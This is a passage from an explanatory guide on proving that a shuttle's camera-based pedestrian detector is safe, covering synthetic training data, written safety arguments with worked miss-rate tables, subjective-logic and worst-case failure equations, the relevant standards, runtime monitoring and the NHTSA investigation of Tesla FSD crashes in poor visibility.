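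For the dangerous cases, the engineer can feed the misses measured on real images, with their distances and durations, into a simulation of the tracker, brakes and traffic. The simulator then has to reproduce how the shuttle moves, but not how a pedestrian looks. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) also said that a simulation good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. The results from the indoor car support separating the two. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planner the true obstacle positions, the gap between the simulated and real paths shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The method fails if the simulated shuttle takes a path from which nobody recorded images, because the engineer then doesn't know what the detector would have missed.

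### A loop that finds gaps and fills them

Synthetic images can also go into the training data, to repair a weakness that testing has found. Moustafa and colleagues propose a loop that combines both uses:

1. The team derives from the safety requirements the conditions in which the detector has to work.
2. It generates test images for combinations of a few conditions at a time, with larger combinations where safety depends on them.
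3. It measures the detector on these images and separates weaknesses that more data could cure from errors due to noise or ambiguity, such as a figure too blurred for anyone to recognise.
4. It generates further images of the weak conditions with the same pipeline, adds them to the real training images and retrains the detector.
5. It tests again, revises the requirements if necessary and repeats the loop.

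The loop is attractive because the safety requirements help decide which images to make. In ordinary active learning, the team chooses new training images for which the model's confidence is low, which can miss dangerous cases that the model gets wrong with high confidence. The loop would also save a team from waiting months to collect enough real images of wheelchair users on wet nights.

The approach is so far only a proposal. Moustafa and colleagues claim that it "effectively mitigates model limitations", but their paper contains no experiment. They recognise that synthetic images differ from real ones, so they propose mixing the two in training, and they intend to study how differences in colour, blur and object position affect the result. Nobody will know how much of any improvement would carry over to the road until someone runs the loop and tests the retrained detector on real images.

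### Why the proof needs real images

Step 4 creates a problem for step 5 because a detector trained and tested on images from the same pipeline can pass by learning the pipeline's peculiarities.

Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 30% of people behind prams. The engineer adds 5,000 generated pictures of such people to the training data, and the retrained detector misses only 2% of those in new pictures from the same generator. But the generator always draws a thin bright edge between person and pram, and the detector has learned to rely on that edge. It still misses 22 of 100 real people behind prams. More pictures from this generator would not reveal the problem, because they would all have the edge. Testing on pictures from a different generator would be a better check, though two generators trained on similar photographs may share a flaw.

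Only real images that played no part in training or in deciding what to generate can therefore show that the gap is closed. The engineer may not need many. If the contract allows the detector to miss 3% of people behind prams, detecting 100 different people without a miss would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that it meets this limit. With one miss, the engineer would need about 160 people. Volunteers can safely push prams past a parked shuttle, and should also do so in the rain and after dark if the claim covers those conditions.

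Retraining also makes the earlier matched-scene counts out of date. On lit streets, the old detector failed twelve approaches in simulation and twelve in reality. After training on rendered images, the new detector might pass every simulated approach and still fail all twelve real ones. The same simulator would then reveal none of the real failures, so the engineer has to run the matched scenes again with the new detector before relying on its simulated results.

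## Writing and judging the safety argument

The shuttle engineer has test results, pedestrian counts, some matched simulations and a list of differences between the old data and the new route. A reviewer, perhaps an assessor hired by the town, has to use this evidence to decide whether the shuttle may run. The reviewer will mostly see the written argument and the documents it cites, so the engineer has to state clearly which figure supports each claim and what would make that claim false.

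### A model text

Suppose the engineer has since recorded the route with the new camera throughout the autumn, and annotators have labelled 4,000 pedestrian appearances.

| Condition | Share on the route | Labelled appearances | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 45% | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Wet day | 15% | 500 | 7 | 1.4% |
| Dry night | 30% | 1,500 | 39 | 2.6% |
| Wet night | 10% | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |

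The miss rate weighted by the shares is 2.1%. The engineer could now write the argument below. The right-hand column shows what a reviewer should question.

| Part | Text of the argument | Where to press |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Until 30 November, on the route between station and hospital and outside snow, detector version 4.2 misses at most 4% of pedestrian appearances. | Who derived the 4%? Can the tracker and brakes cope if the misses come in long runs? |
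| Measured result | The detector missed 132 of 4,000 appearances. Weighted by condition, that is 2.1%, with an upper 95% bound of 2.7%. | Does the bound treat frames, people or whole evenings as independent? |
| Difference: frequencies | The shares come from the timetable, weather records and 14 days of counting. If wet nights were twice as common and dry days correspondingly rarer, the rate would be 2.8%. | Did the 14 days include a weekend and hospital visiting hours? |
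| Difference: camera | All 4,000 appearances come from the shuttle's own camera and image processing. | Do the version numbers in the recording log match those on the vehicle? |
| Difference: light | The town has lit the one unlit stretch, and the engineer recorded there afterwards. | How many appearances come from that stretch? What does the shuttle do if the lamps fail? |
| Difference: people | The detector missed 7 of 200 wheelchair users (3.5%, interval 1.4% to 7.1%). | How many different people were they? Does the 4% apply to each group or only to the average? |
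| Counter-claim: the detector relies on seeing legs | It missed 9 of 150 people with hidden legs (6%), so the counter-claim stands. The shuttle slows to 10 km/h at the station and the hospital, where most of them appear. | Where do the others appear? |
| Counter-claim: wrong labels hide misses | A second team relabelled a random sample. Wrong or missing labels can hide misses on at most 0.4% of appearances. | Did the team search whole images or only check the existing boxes? |
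| Use outside these conditions | At most 0.3% of appearances, mainly in sudden snow. The argument counts all of them as missed. | Who estimated the 0.3%, and from what? |
| Remaining doubt | No recording shows winter coats or a low winter sun, so the claim ends on 30 November. | What stops the operator from running the shuttle on 1 December? |

Adding the allowances for labels and for use outside the conditions to the 2.7% gives about 3.4%, which is below the 4% limit.

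The recordings only cover the autumn, so the claim is narrower than the whole-year claim the company would have preferred. It is easier to defend a narrow claim and extend it later than to explain why winter doesn't matter. Because the claim has an end date, the operator also has to address the remaining doubt by arranging winter recordings, or else stop the service.

Safety engineers call a counter-claim a defeater. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) describes a method by Goodenough and colleagues that scores an argument by the share of its defeaters that the team has eliminated. Eliminating three out of five gives a score of 3/5, but this doesn't mean the claim is 60% likely to be true. The score also depends on who wrote the list, because a team can raise it by adding counter-claims that are easy to refute. A reviewer should therefore add a few of their own. The counter-claim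 about legs makes the model text more believable, because the engineer did not claim to have eliminated it and described what the shuttle does about it.

The 4% limit is probably the hardest number to defend. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement and how to choose a suitable target value for it. For the shuttle, the limit has to be based on the tracker, the brakes and the speed. Basing it on what the detector happened to achieve would make the claim true but would show nothing about safety.

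### Why a confidence interval does not close the assurance gap

Burton and Herd's "assurance gap", from *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, lies between the estimated and the actual failure rate. Their 2024 paper writes the two sides as a formula:

#{j : A(j) ∧ P(j, M(j))} ÷ #{j : A(j)} ≈ Σ P_ODD(i) over inputs that meet A and G ÷ Σ P_ODD(i) over inputs that meet A

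The sign # means "number of". The left side is the share of test samples j, among those that meet the assumptions A, whose output has a measurable property P, such as a box that overlaps the label. The right side is the weighted success probability from the safety contract. Both sides measure success, so subtracting each from 1 gives the failure rate. The assurance gap is any difference between the two sides that the sign ≈ allows.

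The left side differs from the right in several ways. It replaces the guarantee with something the team can measure, and overlap with a wrong label guarantees nothing. It gives every sample equal weight. It also uses a finite number of samples, which is the only difference that a confidence interval covers. If a detector passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, the 95% interval for its pass rate runs from 99.4% to 99.6%. A hundred times as many tests of the same kind would make the interval ten times narrower, but it would still apply only to the left side.

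Burton and Herd use a scale of four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow to explain what is missing. Applied to the shuttle, the levels look like this:

- Level 1 is chance in the world itself. Even with a known miss rate, nobody can predict whether the detector will miss the next person.
- Level 2 is doubt about a probability. The 4,000 appearances determine the miss rate only roughly, and a confidence interval expresses how roughly.
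- Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete. The engineer has no winter recordings, and no calculation on the autumn recordings can make up for that.
- Level 4 is doubt about how the system and its surroundings work. Perhaps light and road surface are the wrong conditions to divide the data by, because the detector's misses depend on something nobody has listed.

Burton and Herd consider reliable numbers impossible at level 4, where a team has to rely largely on qualitative judgement. The team can still support that judgement with evidence, for example by showing that misses don't cluster within any condition and that a feature comparison found no unexplained difference between the test images and the route. A reviewer can examine these findings but can't convert them into a percentage.

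### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic is an attempt to put numbers on doubts at level 3. It describes what someone thinks of a claim as an opinion with three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r observations in favour and s against, the parts are

b = r ÷ (r + s + W), d = s ÷ (r + s + W), u = W ÷ (r + s + W)

W is normally 2. With no observations the uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as observations come in. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability assumed without any evidence, often 0.5. The expected probability that the claim is true is b + a·u. Each opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is, which gives a 95% interval for that rate.

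This form is useful because it allows doubt about one piece of evidence to weaken another. Let R be the opinion about recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) and T the opinion about whether the data deserve trust. Trust discounting combines them like this:

b = b_T · b_R

d = b_T · d_R

u = d_T + u_T + b_T · u_R

Disbelief in the data becomes uncertainty about recall, because a wrong label removes a reason to think that the detector finds people but doesn't show that it misses them.

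Herd and Burton tried this on a network that recognises German traffic signs. The network found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. The resulting opinion was (0.975, 0.021, 0.004), with a 95% interval from 95.6% to 99.1%. Discounting for the network's sometimes misplaced confidence reduced the lower bound to 94%. They then varied the assumed share of listed conditions that the data cover. The lower bound was 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage.

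### Forty thousand tests and one unexplained figure

In 2026, Burton and colleagues published an example in which a detector must reach a recall of 98%. It passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests. Of 1,000 labels checked, 997 are correct. The data's supplier puts the data's representativeness at 99.5% but doesn't explain the figure. Burton and colleagues report an adjusted recall of 98.76%, with a lower 95% bound below the target.

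Applying the trust discounting from the 2024 paper step by step, with a base rate of 0.5 and the supplier's 99.5% taken directly as belief, gives the following:

| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Tests and labels | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
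| Tests, labels and the supplier's figure | 0.9850 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 99.0% | 97.2% |

The expected recall of 99.0% differs from the published 98.76%, as does the product of the three rates, 98.71%. A different base rate or another way of combining the opinions could explain the difference, and a reviewer should ask for the exact calculation. The verdict is the same, since the lower bound misses the target in both the published result and the table.

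That verdict depends on the supplier's figure, which nobody has explained. The tests and labels alone give a lower bound above 98%, and including the supplier's figure brings it below. More testing would not help, since the bound would still be 97.2% with a million tests at the same pass rate. An uncertainty of 0.01 corresponds to only about 200 observations (2 ÷ 200 = 0.01), so the method in effect treats the 40,000 tests as about 200.

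This penalty is harsh, because recall would still be 98.5%, which meets the target, even if all of the uncertainty in the last row turned out to be misses. The bound is lower because the Beta distribution converts uncertainty into a small number of observations, which leaves a wide range of plausible values for recall. That conversion is a convention. Herd and Burton say that their distributions quantify "subjective trust", and that further studies have to show how well they capture the actual statistical uncertainty. So 97.2% is a reasonable warning that the evidence is weaker than it looks, but nobody should report it as a measured limit on recall.

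The label check also raises the question of whether the checkers looked for people who had not been labelled. If they looked only at existing labels, a figure of 997 out of 1,000 would be compatible with annotators having missed one person in twenty.

### What could 99.5% representative mean?

The supplier's figure could mean quite different things, with different effects on the claim.

| Possible meaning | What follows for recall in service |
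|---|---|
| 99.5% of what the vehicle will meet falls within the tested conditions | The other 0.5% can lower recall by at most about half a percentage point |
| The data contain 99.5% of the listed combinations of conditions | No limit follows, because the missing combinations could be common on the route |
| The total variation distance between the data and the target is 0.005 | Recall changes by less than half a point, if only the proportions differ |
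| The supplier is 99.5% sure that the data are representative | There is a small chance that the test has little bearing on the route, with no estimate of how much worse recall would then be |

All of these also need a named target environment. A dataset can be 99.5% representative of German motorways and still be useless for a hospital entrance. If the supplier didn't know where the vehicle would drive or which camera it would carry, the figure can't show how well the dataset matches that environment and camera, which the safety argument needs to establish.

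The figure also comes without counts, so there is no basis for setting its uncertainty in the calculation. If the supplier had checked 200 situations from the route and found 199 of them represented in the data, the rate would still be 99.5%, but belief would drop to 0.985 and the lower bound on recall would fall to 95.4%. If the supplier can't say how the figure arose, it is sensible to leave it out and compare the data with the route directly.

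### Adding up the ways to fail

A simpler method appears in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, by Michael Kläs and three colleagues at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany. It adds the failures that a test can't show to those that it can:

p_unsafe ≤ p_test · (1 − p_out) + p_out

p_test is the upper confidence bound on the failure rate in the test, and p_out is the probability of use outside the tested scope. Nobody can test everything outside the scope, so the equation assumes the worst, that the model fails there every time. To allow for wrong labels, the team adds the share of faulty labels, p_label, to p_test. This assumes that behind each wrong label is a failure that the test counted as a success.

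The vehicle may catch some problems itself. Let p_caught be the share of failures that trigger a warning, and p_noticed the share of out-of-scope use that the vehicle recognises. The equation becomes

p_unsafe ≤ (p_test + p_label) · (1 − p_out − p_caught) + p_out · (1 − p_noticed)

Kläs and colleagues give the example of a system that must recognise stop signs on German public streets and may fail on at most 0.2% of them. The table shows the highest failure rate allowed in the test, depending on what the safety argument includes.

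| What the argument includes | Limit with perfect labels | Limit with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| The test result only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the scope (0.05%), such as driving into France or meeting redesigned signs | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also: warnings catch at least 30% of the failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also: GPS recognises about half of the use outside the scope | 0.25% | 0.15% |

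In a test with 100,000 images and a confidence level of 99.99%, the first row allows fewer than 149 missed signs if the labels are perfect. If one label in a thousand is wrong, it allows fewer than 64, less than half as many. No detector could pass with the share of missing or misplaced labels found in the KITTI pedestrian data, which is at least 13%. The team would have to correct the labels before making this kind of argument.

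The 30% credited to warnings may be too high. It comes from 200 failures that the test revealed, of which the warnings caught 85. Failures hidden by wrong labels are likely to be harder cases, and the warnings may catch fewer of them. Kläs and colleagues are also cautious about taking credit for checks that detect when the system is outside its scope. They accept a GPS check, because a team can estimate its effect, but consider it questionable to quantify the effect of software that recognises unfamiliar images, because no one has a representative collection of everything outside the scope.

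For the shuttle, the equation has one serious omission, which is that it doesn't account for unrepresentative test data. Kläs and colleagues require test data that are unseen by the model, representative and correctly labelled, but they quantify only the correctness of the labels. A test set from the right town with too few wet nights is still inside the scope, so p_out doesn't cover the problem. The engineer has to account for it in p_test, by reweighting the results or by testing on recordings from the route, as in the model text.

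### The two methods on the same numbers

Applied to the 2026 example, the equation leads to the opposite verdict. Take upper bounds that hold together with 95% confidence, which are 0.57% for test failures and 0.87% for wrong labels. Read the supplier's figure as 0.5% of use outside the tested conditions. The failure rate is then at most

(0.57% + 0.87%) · 0.995 + 0.5% = 1.94%

so recall is at least 98.06%, just above the target. With trust discounting, the lower bound was 97.2%, well below it. But the pass is fragile. If use outside the tested conditions were 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the equation would give 2.04% and the detector would fail. A reviewer who sees either calculation should draw the same practical conclusion, that the supplier's figure has to be replaced by a measurement.

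The equation is the better choice for a headline figure because every term is the probability of an event that someone could count, and the result is an upper limit if the terms are right. That limit can be too pessimistic, since a model won't fail on everything outside its scope and a wrong label won't always hide a failure. Subjective logic is more flexible because it can include an expert's judgement that something is "very likely". It also helps find which piece of evidence weakens the argument most, as it did with the supplier's figure, but its results depend on conventions that few readers of a safety case will know.

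The base rate is one such convention, and it can matter a great deal. *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) divides the argument into one claim about what happens when the assumptions hold and another about what happens when they don't. This structure is good because it forces the team to say what the vehicle does when an assumption fails, for example when it snows. In the paper's example, the expected recall is 97.9% if the assumptions hold, and the expected probability that they hold is 91.1%. The paper assumes nothing is known about the case where they don't hold, so it gives that case an expected success rate of 50%, which is the base rate.

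The ordinary rule for combining probabilities gives an overall expectation of 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or 93.6%, but Herd and colleagues print 98%. Their printed belief and uncertainty (0.89 and 0.092) produce 98% only with a base rate of about 0.98, so the calculation seems to apply the good results from the known case to the unknown one. If the model fails whenever the assumptions do, as Kläs and colleagues would assume, the figure is 89.2%. Herd and colleagues' lower bound of 89.6% is close to this and is the more useful of their two results. A reviewer should always check what value a safety argument uses for the unknown case.

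### What standards and regulators ask for

Neither method is compulsory. The documents that a developer of automated vehicles or aircraft is likely to encounter specify what to argue but don't set most of the numbers.

| Document | What it asks about data and environment | What it leaves to the applicant | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find the triggering conditions, reduce the unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion | The criterion, the validation targets and the amount of testing | International standard, published in 2022 |
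| ISO/PAS 8800 | Treat datasets as part of the safety work, with their own requirements, safety analysis and verification | Measurable limits for each property of a dataset | Publicly available specification, published in 2024, a step short of a full standard |
| AMLAS | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and justify any discrepancy | What counts as sufficient for each | Voluntary guidance from the University of York, published in 2021 |
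| EASA's guidance | Show that the data are complete and representative of the ODD | The metrics, the thresholds and the target distribution | Concept paper with "anticipated" means of compliance |

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists four grounds on which ISO 21448 accepts a risk as tolerable: the new system is at least as good overall as the one it replaces, its benefits outweigh the risks it adds, the developer has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or the added risk is small compared with the natural risk of death. Developers then break the chosen criterion down into validation targets for classes of scenario. The shuttle's 4% would be one such target. The choice of ground affects what evidence the argument needs. Showing that a shuttle is safer than a human driver requires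 accident statistics from comparable routes, while showing that the developer did everything practicable requires a record of the measures considered and rejected.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies the same approach to AI components and their data, and complements the older standards. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) says that existing standards give high-level guidance, and proposes turning dataset properties into measurable requirements that a team can trace to a safety goal. For the shuttle, "the data shall be representative" could become "at least 1,000 labelled appearances on wet nights, from at least 20 evenings, with the release camera", which a reviewer can check in an afternoon.

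AMLAS guides a team through developing a model and writing the argument for each stage. It says that safety claims about a model are meaningful only within the wider system and its operating context, which is a reason to name the route and the camera in the claim. A change in the environment can undermine an argument that was sound when the team wrote it. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* gives frost and dimmer light as examples, and says performance should stay "reasonably unaffected" by such changes.

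EASA, the European aviation regulator, goes into the most detail about test data. According to Stefani and colleagues, it expects applicants to state quality requirements for all their data (objective DA-04) and to verify that the test data are complete and representative enough across the whole operational design domain (ODD) (DM-08). It also expects them to test statistically whether the data follow the distribution prescribed for the input space (DM-07-2) and to cover pairs of operating parameters (LM-16). EASA and Collins Aerospace tried such statistical tests on data about the remaining life of aircraft parts and found that a test can reject data that visibly match the target distribution.

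The expectation about distributions has a loophole, because the applicant also prescribes the distribution. Deriving it from the test data would guarantee a match, as it would for an ODD. The documentation has to state where the distribution came from, and a reviewer should look this up first.

### Errors to look for

Most weak arguments about test data fail in ways that a reviewer can recognise without repeating a single test.

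| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The claim has no environment | The text says that the detector finds 98% of pedestrians, with no route, season, camera or software version |
| The ODD stands in for the real streets | Every piece of evidence concerns the ODD's labels, and none comes from the route |
| A larger sample answers a question about the data | The reviewer asks about the new camera, and the reply is a narrower confidence interval |
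| Evidence comes from an earlier version | The test report is older than the latest retraining or camera update |
| Two safeguards share a weakness | The argument multiplies the failure rates of the detector and its monitor, although both use the same camera |
| A repaired fault passes on familiar images | The images that prove the repair also appear in the records of the retraining |
| The team chose its measure after seeing the results | The report uses different measures of representativeness for different conditions, and all of them pass |
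| A worst case disappears into an average | The overall rate meets the target, but the report gives no rates for individual conditions or groups of people |
| Nobody tried to refute the claim | The team that built the detector wrote all the counter-claims, and none of them is still open |

Weaknesses shared by a detector and its monitor are easy to underestimate. Suppose the detector misses 2% of people and the monitor is assumed to overlook 10% of those misses, for a combined rate of 0.2%. If a dirty lens causes half of the misses and also blinds the monitor, the monitor overlooks at least half of them, and the combined rate is at least 1%. The monitor's rate therefore has to be measured on the detector's actual misses, recorded in the conditions that cause them.

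The functional safety standard ISO 26262 rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and gives low-risk combinations the label QM, for quality management, instead of a safety integrity level. Some developers wrongly conclude that a component with this label needs no safety argument. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues describe a counterexample, a hands-off driving function. The driver remains responsible, so the function's unintended activation is labelled QM. But if its perception software misclassifies the road as suitable, the function prompts the driver to let go of the wheel where the car can't steer safely. They rate the possible injuries as severe. Nothing in the car has broken down, so an analysis of malfunctions won't find the problem. A reviewer who finds a perception component labelled QM should ask for the separate analysis that ISO 21448 requires, and should check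 in particular what happens when the component is wrong about where the vehicle is.

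## Checking the argument after release

The assessor has accepted the argument and the shuttle is running. The argument covers one route, one camera and version 4.2 of the detector until 30 November. Any of these can change without anyone updating the document.

The hospital may put up a construction fence, or a street lamp may fail. The camera's supplier may change the exposure control in a routine update. During roadworks, the operator may send the shuttle down a side street that nobody recorded. Operating the shuttle may also show that the argument was wrong from the start, because people on the route do something nobody had listed.

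UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to check the argument after release. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold counts as evidence against that claim. Some indicators are lagging, such as the number of accidents, and others are leading, such as the number of detections with low confidence. Many assumptions in the shuttle's safety case need only simple indicators. For example, the claim that 10% of pedestrian appearances occur on wet nights could have a threshold of 15%, with the share calculated each month from weather records and pedestrian counts.

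### What each check can detect

Indicators for the detector itself are harder to build. Four kinds of check are available.

| Check | What it compares | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Position, time, weather and light with the written ODD | Snow, a diversion, a dark street lamp | A dangerous condition that the ODD allows |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | The current image with the training images | A smeared lens, a new kind of vehicle | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
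| Disagreement between sensors | Camera detections with LiDAR or radar | An obstacle that only the camera missed | A person whom both sensors missed |
| Later labelling | The detector's output with what people find in saved recordings | Misses that set off no alarm | Anything the shuttle didn't record |

A vehicle can monitor part of its ODD with a satellite receiver and a clock, but it has to recognise a wet road or an illegible sign by sight. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether general models that combine images and text can recognise such conditions without special training. If they can, a team could add a condition to the ODD by describing it in words. The researchers collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, mostly taken in daylight and chosen to show the concept clearly. These images are an easy test, because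 a shuttle needs the monitor most at dusk in thickening fog. The score also counts only whether the model names the right concept, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

A monitor can also learn from the detector's past results. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained one on labelled results and the conditions of each image. It produces human-readable rules, such as that the detector is reliable in clear weather on a city street by day at a certain image contrast. They report that it prevented more hazardous situations than other monitors on their driving data, while keeping the function available. Such a monitor could learn that wet nights are acceptable with a clean lens but not with a dirty one, though it can only learn about conditions that are measured.

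Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have a more basic weakness. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar images can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, so they judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches. They also note that the reaction has to fit the problem. If a dog crosses the road and the network has no category for dogs, running the same network again can't produce the right answer, so the vehicle has to brake for an unknown object.

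A LiDAR sensor may detect an object where the camera detects nobody. Stopping for every such object would make the shuttle almost unusable, because LiDAR alone can't reliably distinguish a person from a vehicle. The shuttle can still save the recording whenever the two sensors' results differ, which takes few resources and gives the labellers good recordings to start with.

### Why failure counts come out too low

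There is usually no label to show that a detector has missed a person on the road. Passengers notice when the shuttle brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, but if the detector misses a real pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, there is no record of the miss unless another sensor registered them.

Suppose the shuttle saves recordings of 9,000 pedestrian appearances in a month. Its monitors flag some of them, and labellers find 60 misses in the flagged recordings. Dividing 60 by 9,000 gives a miss rate of 0.7%, against 2.1% in the safety argument, but this leaves out any misses in the unflagged recordings, which nobody has checked. The engineer has a random tenth of these labelled, and the labellers find 13 more misses. Each of the 13 represents ten misses, so the estimated total is 60 + 130 = 190, or 2.1%. The 95% interval is about 1.4% to 3.1%, and it is wider if the misses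 cluster on a few evenings.

A count based only on flagged scenes can also make the detector appear to improve when it hasn't. If an update makes the monitors less sensitive, they flag fewer misses and the count falls. The random sample protects against this, so the engineer should keep collecting it even in months when no alarm goes off.

### Updating confidence during operation

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, from March 2026, uses an indicator to update the degree of belief in a claim. It applies subjective logic, the system of belief, disbelief and uncertainty described in the previous section, to a claim about the first section's detector of traffic cones at construction sites. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.9558 and a disbelief of 0.0434 before the researchers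 add uncertainty for their doubts about the dataset.

The update works like this:

1. For every frame, a program counts the cones within a set distance and the cones that the detector missed. If it missed half or more, the frame is a violation.
2. Ten frames form a window. Eight good frames and two violations give a belief of 8/12, a disbelief of 2/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12.
3. The program adds the window's evidence to the existing evidence for the claim.
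4. It then moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the window's disbelief.

As a formula, this is

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

where ω is the opinion about the claim and ω_SPI the opinion from the window. The sign ⊕ adds up the evidence, ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, and ⊠ applies the penalty. On the simplest reading of "in proportion", the penalty multiplies the belief by 1 − d_SPI, where d_SPI is the window's disbelief. The table applies this to the cone detector, once with the test counts alone and once with the uncertainty raised to 0.10, an invented value.

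| | Test counts alone | Uncertainty raised to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at release | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| After ten good frames | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| After eight good frames and two violations instead | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Good frames then needed to regain the belief at release | About 8,900 | About 35 |

With ordinary counting, the two violations would lower belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9551. The researchers chose the penalty because a violation should prompt immediate action, while a period without violations is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

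The last row shows that greater doubt about the test data has a side effect. The alarm fades much sooner, because the new frames outweigh the little evidence the team started with. At 30 frames a second, 8,900 frames take five minutes and 35 take just over a second. The team judges how much uncertainty to add, so the speed of recovery also depends on that judgement.

The researchers ran the method on construction sites in the driving simulator CARLA. In one scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered. Belief rose during a stretch without violations. A short stretch at night provided few frames, so considerable uncertainty remained. The calculation therefore reacts as the researchers intended, but the runs don't test whether a belief of 0.8 is right after such a scene.

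The indicator has two flaws that would matter on a real road. A frame without cones counts as a success, so confidence in the cone detector rises while the car drives along a motorway with no cones. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in the claim of 95.66% recall would keep rising. Leaving out frames without cones and counting cones instead of frames would easily fix both flaws. The assumption that windows are independent is harder to fix, because a badly placed row of cones affects consecutive windows. The paper leaves this problem for future work.

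The simulator also supplies the true position of every cone, which a real car doesn't have. The shuttle engineer could instead feed in the labelled random sample each month. When evidence arrives this rarely, the researchers suggest letting uncertainty grow between updates, so that old results gradually lose weight.

### Tesla's crashes in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that the driver has to supervise. The crashes involve both a perception system and its monitor. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

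NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency must take this step before it can pursue a recall, and that it is examining six more crashes for a possible link.

| Statement | Standing |
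|---|---|
| In the crashes reviewed, FSD did not recognise the poor visibility, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash, or both | The regulator's preliminary finding |
| In further crashes in similar surroundings, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it | The regulator's finding, from Tesla's answers |
| An update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's own analysis |
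| The warning software is defective | Alleged and under investigation |
| Drivers didn't realise that they had to take over | Possible, according to the regulator |
| Tesla's test data contained too little fog, glare or dust | Unknown |

The second row describes failures of perception. In a planning failure, FSD would have detected the vehicle ahead and driven on regardless. An outside observer often can't tell which kind of failure occurred. NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations with FSD, which seem to occur most often at intersections. A car that runs a red light may have missed the light, or detected it and chosen the wrong action. Without the car's logs, such a case shouldn't count as evidence about perception.

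The last row matters most for measurement relevance. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the size of the training, validation and test datasets behind two versions of the warning software. It also asked how many examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, and how often the software was right and wrong. An assessor should ask a developer the same questions before release.

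The answers were due on 12 August. Until they are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the cameras met conditions that Tesla's testing had not covered. The limitation may have been well known. In its letter, the regulator requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The regulator also describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common, so testers could probably have listed them in advance.

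Nine crashes is probably a minimum. NHTSA reports that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, which may have led to under-reporting. None of the nine came to the agency through an owner's complaint.

*Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) reports that the investigation was still open in October 2026 and covered about 3.2 million vehicles. On 13 October, a Tesla hit a parked police car on a closed motorway in California. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on or established that poor visibility played a part, so the crash can't yet be added to the nine.

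### What to do with a new finding

Suppose the hospital puts up a mesh construction fence in October. A man steps out from behind it, and the shuttle brakes hard. Its log contains no detection of him until he is nine metres away.

The operator should first slow the shuttle to 10 km/h near the fence. This adds a few seconds per trip, while waiting for a full explanation could have much worse consequences. In the Tesla case, work on the update to the warning software began in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. The paper with the cone example suggests that a team may want to ignore brief drops in confidence to avoid switching back and forth. That is sensible when deciding whether to lift a restriction or start retraining, but less necessary when imposing a minor restriction that the operator can reverse the next day.

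The engineer then works through five steps.

1. **Reproduce the failure.** The engineer runs the saved camera data through version 4.2 again. If the detector finds the man early this time, the fault may lie in timing or in the tracker. If it misses him again, the engineer films volunteers behind the fence to see whether it misses them too.
2. **Add it to the list of differences.** "People behind mesh" becomes a new stratum with a date. A count on the route puts its share at 2% of appearances.
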